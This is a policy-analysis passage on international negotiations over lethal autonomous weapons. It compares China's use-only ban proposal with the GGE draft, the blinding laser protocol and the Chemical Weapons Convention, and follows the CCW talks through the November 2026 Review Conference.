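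The GGE's draft text separates the description of LAWS from the prohibitions. The December 2025 version describes LAWS as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. A weapon can fit this description even if it can be stopped, is not indiscriminate and cannot learn. Fitting the description does not make a weapon illegal, as Pakistan and France both stressed in August 2026. The draft's main prohibitions cover LAWS that are indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC supports these prohibitions and would add a ban on LAWS that target people.

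The table applies these proposals to the five test cases. The GGE columns follow the December 2025 draft.

| Weapon | China's 2022 ban | Russia's 2018 definition | GGE description of LAWS | GGE prohibitions | ICRC's additional ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close-in defence gun | No | No | Yes, in automatic mode | No | No |
| Anti-personnel landmine | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it counts as LAWS |
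| Radar-hunting loitering munition | No | No | Yes | Some uses | No |
| Learning drone swarm with a stop command | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | If nobody can anticipate and limit its effects | If it targets people |
| Imagined weapon with all five | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The landmine is unclear because a pressure plate may be too simple to "identify" or "select" anything. The ICRC's proposals could permit the loitering munition, because they would let LAWS attack military radars, which the ICRC counts as military by nature. But a long flight could make an attack unlawful if the users could not foresee what would be near the radar when the weapon struck. Brazil warned of a similar problem in August 2026, saying that circumstances can change substantially while a munition circles for hours or even days. It wanted a weapon to count as LAWS unless people had determined the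 time and circumstances of the attack as well as the target.

Any weapon that China would ban is indiscriminate, so the GGE's prohibitions would cover it too. They would also cover indiscriminate weapons that never learn or that have an off switch. China's proposal has the advantage of calling for a binding instrument, whereas the GGE left the legal status of its text open.

On 31 August 2026, China commented on the GGE's description of LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back future technologies. China found the paragraph's general structure meaningful but asked for two changes. It wanted to delete a sentence under which a system can count as LAWS even if a human has programmed it or chosen a set of potential targets, because the sentence might cover ordinary missiles. It also wanted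 to add that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

The first request had some basis, although the next sentence of the draft already excluded weapons whose users had determined the specific target or group of targets. The second would have created a large loophole. A drone designed to destroy trucks might also be able to hunt people, but its owner could say it was not designed for that. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has this problem. It covers only weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and governments have argued that white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke fall outside it. India preferred the words "designed to", but acknowledged at the same session that the protocol's wording had led to disputes.

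On 31 August China did not ask for termination, indiscriminate effect or evolution to be part of the description. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on design purpose. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening, and China later welcomed it. China has therefore gone along with a much broader description of LAWS than its own from 2018, but this does not commit it to a broader ban. In its 2022 paper, China had already separated the definition of LAWS from the class of weapons to prohibit, and the criticism that its ban would be too narrow now applies mainly to that class.

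## Banning use but not development

The ban that China called for in April 2018 covered only use, so a government could still have built and kept a weapon with all five characteristics. Two months later, Wareham wrote that China supported a ban on use "but not development or production". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went much further in its closing statement, published by Human Rights Watch, which urged every state to adopt laws against developing, producing and using these weapons.

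That same Friday, the Chinese air force published details of a coming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which would also explore new ideas for fighting with swarms. Kania took the timing as a sign that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. But the two announcements were compatible, because China had not offered to restrict development, and a swarm that its operators could call off would not have met China's definition anyway.

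### Lasers and chemical weapons

China's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban researching, producing or stockpiling them. It also exempts lasers that blind someone incidentally while an army is using them for a legitimate purpose, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment.

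The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has also joined, goes much further. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare and destroy any they have, and international inspectors visit military sites and civilian chemical plants.

| | China's call of April 2018 | Blinding laser protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
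| Use | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Transfer to others | Not banned | Banned | Banned |
| Development and production | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |
| Possession | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |
| International inspections | None proposed | None | Yes |

Taken literally, a ban on "use only" is narrower than the protocol China wanted to copy, which also bans transfers. The difference could matter because China exports armed drones. If the definition ever covered Chinese manufacturers' products, a ban on transfers might cost them sales, while a ban on use would affect only armies at war.

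It is also unclear whether China still wants to ban only use. In its 2022 working paper, China proposed an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems" and did not limit the prohibition to use. But it again named the laser protocol as the example to follow, so it probably did not mean to extend the ban to development.

### The case for banning only use

Civilian and military AI overlap heavily. Software that helps a delivery drone recognise a parked van could help an armed drone find a truck. In its April 2018 paper, which Kania quotes, China warned states not to start from fixed assumptions or a "prejudged outcome" that might hold back AI. She adds that China's own policy of "civil-military fusion" blurs the boundary between civilian and military AI, which makes it harder to restrict one without affecting the other.

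The campaigners answered this in their closing statement by passing on a suggestion from the engineers and roboticists in their coalition to define the weapons by the functions of selecting and engaging targets. A treaty drafted that way would not cover the delivery drone. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar overlap by allowing toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The overlap is therefore a rather weak argument against banning development, although such a ban would need careful drafting.

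Verification is a more serious problem. A weapon's autonomy may depend mostly on its software, and engineers could replace the software the day after an inspection. The Soviet Union also broke a development ban that had no inspectors, running a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans both development and possession.

A ban on using autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. Gas leaves chemical traces and blinding lasers leave injuries, but a crater looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. To prove that an army had broken China's ban, investigators would have to show that nobody could have stopped the weapon and that it had learned beyond what people expected. The best evidence for both would be in the developers' design documents and test records. If states cannot obtain these records, they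 will struggle to enforce a ban on either use or development.

The best argument for China's approach is that a ban on use can also discourage development, since armies have little reason to pay for weapons they may not fire. This seems to have happened with blinding lasers. In 1995, a Chinese state company was offering a portable one at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's project that October, just as states were adopting the protocol. National weapons reviews, which China has to conduct, add to the effect because reviewers can reject a weapon during development if a treaty forbids its use.

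Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Autonomy is worth more to them, since it lets a weapon react faster than a person and keep working when an enemy jams its radio. Few professional armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so the laser precedent fits a ban on those weapons much better than a ban on autonomous weapons in general.

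### Stockpiles and rivals

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The main powers in Europe held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them in battle, probably in part because they feared retaliation. This is some evidence that a ban on use can hold even when states keep stockpiles. But Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol. They could do so because they had been free to prepare the weapons beforehand.

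With autonomous weapons, the step from lawful possession to unlawful use could be much quicker. An army might keep a thousand drones that obey a stop command, then remove the command with a software update on the first night of a war. Other governments would get no warning. A development ban would also have trouble with these drones, because they would be legal until the update, but it would at least forbid engineers to write and test the update in peacetime.

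The effect on rivals may matter more than sudden use. A government that cannot see what its rival is building will tend to overestimate it, and a ban on use won't correct this unless it also requires states to declare what they have. Kania was not surprised that major militaries would hesitate to constrain development while rivals were seeking an advantage. If they all hesitate for that reason, they will all keep building.

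China's only suggestion for limiting development is voluntary. In the passage on "acceptable" weapons in its 2022 paper, it wrote that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". It did not say what a restrained programme would leave out or how another government could recognise one, so a state that cut back would have to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

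Outside pressure sometimes restrains developers without a treaty. A few days before the April 2018 meeting, AI experts called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a centre for defence AI with an arms manufacturer. According to Wareham, its president responded that KAIST did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Boycotts probably have limited reach, because military laboratories do not need the goodwill of foreign colleagues the way universities do.

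Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. As a step between self-restraint and a treaty, Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that the United States and China would take it up. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese military, said at the same event that those two countries should lead the rule-making. Unlike China's proposed ban, a moratorium would address development directly. It would also bring back the problem of verification, though with two main parties to satisfy instead of 128.

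The exemption for development matters more if the ban defines LAWS broadly. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, the exemption lets armies build something they mostly don't want. If states based the ban on the much broader description of LAWS in the GGE's draft, the same exemption would let them stockpile nearly every kind of loitering munition and drone swarm.

### What China is building

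Kania wrote in 2018 that the Chinese military was pursuing swarms, AI that supports commanders' decisions, and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which AI helps to analyse and counter an enemy's signals. The military showed its interest in uncrewed weapons at its parade in Beijing in September 2025, where it displayed combat drones, armed ground robots and large uncrewed submarines. But a parade reveals very little about autonomy, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for an operator.

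In his Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako claims more directly that China is developing many of the capabilities its ban would leave out, but he names no systems. Neither he nor Kania identifies a Chinese weapon that has all five characteristics. The evidence supports the view that China has a strong interest in keeping development unrestricted, but not the more alarming idea that it exempted development to build the weapons it wants to ban.

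### Why China might want this kind of ban

The first of Kania's several explanations is "legal warfare", the Chinese military's term for using law as a weapon. In her account, the military seeks to exploit legal frameworks without being constrained by them, and to seize "legal principle superiority" over an adversary. A ban that China could support without giving anything up would serve this purpose well. But the explanation fits almost anything China might do, because support for a ban would count as seizing the moral high ground and refusal would count as avoiding constraint.

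Kania's suggestion that China wanted to put pressure on the United States is easier to test. She reasoned that democratic societies are more sensitive to public opinion, so a popular ban would embarrass their militaries more than China's. If this were the main motive, China should have taken every easy opportunity to side with the majority against Washington, but it passed up a good one in November 2025, when it abstained on a UN resolution that the United States opposed.

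Kania also expected the military's preference for central control to keep it from using fully autonomous weapons. This would explain why China finds it easy to renounce using a machine that nobody can stop. It explains less well why China exempts development, since an army that distrusts such machines could give up building them too. One guess is that the generals want to study what a rival might deploy.

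China says it is balancing security against humanitarian concerns. In 2022 it called LAWS both "a tool to maintain national security" and a humanitarian matter, and it asked countries to balance "legitimate defense development" against humanitarian concerns. It repeated the point in its November 2025 working paper, which described the security side as "legitimate military security needs." A ban on use alone follows fairly naturally from this view, because civilians suffer when an army uses a weapon, while a government may feel safer merely for having it. But rivals feel less safe when that government has the weapon, and China's papers do not address this.

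These motives can coexist. Qiao-Franco and Bode found that different groups in China shape its position, so a diplomat may sincerely want a ban that an air force officer tolerates because the air force loses nothing by it. China is not opposed in principle to restricting development, since it accepted a ban on developing chemical weapons. Kania cites Iain Johnston's finding that since Mao, China has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrain it. But she notes that in 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of those talks.

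### Waiting for conditions to ripen

China now puts a condition on its support for a treaty. According to Mako in the Lieber Institute article, China said in 2024 that it would back a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after consensus on definitions and scope. It repeated the condition in October 2025 at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee.

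States usually settle a treaty's definitions while they negotiate it, because a government's view of the right definition depends on what the treaty would forbid. A state can reasonably want to know what a treaty covers before signing it, but requiring consensus on definitions before negotiations begin lets any state prevent the negotiations by refusing to agree. China could block them itself or leave that to Russia.

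On 6 November 2025, a few weeks after China restated the condition, the First Committee adopted a resolution that called for the GGE to complete the elements of an instrument. 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Mako took this as a sign that the resolution had not changed the major powers' calculations, and he saw no reason to expect a marked change in China's position soon.

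The next year's resolution went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. The committee adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China therefore did not vote against negotiations, but Løvold does not report how the other states voted, so it is unclear from his account whether China had moved from abstention to support.

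### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the GGE should do next. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to finish the negotiations in one year.

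China appears to have been among the states more favourable to a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting lists China and Iran, along with European and NATO members, among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for one. That phrase covers a wide range of views, since the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. The summary gives no details of what China said about use, development or the five characteristics.

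The wording of the mandate grew weaker through the last night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which is openly sympathetic to the states that wanted a treaty. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

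The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states would have until 2028 to do so and had not committed to binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States had suggested taking five years to sort out a mandate. Because the reference to prohibitions was removed, the mandate does not specify whether the instrument should ban anything or whether a ban should cover development.

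Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and does not mention China. Whatever China intended, the conference went rather well for it. China could say it had been willing to accept a protocol, and it took on no new obligation. The talks also stayed in the CCW, which China had called "the most appropriate forum" a year earlier, and decisions there still require consensus.

Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to look outside the CCW. In a separate process like the one that produced the cluster munitions treaty, neither Russia nor China could veto the text. The participants could ban development as well as use, and China would have to decide whether to join.
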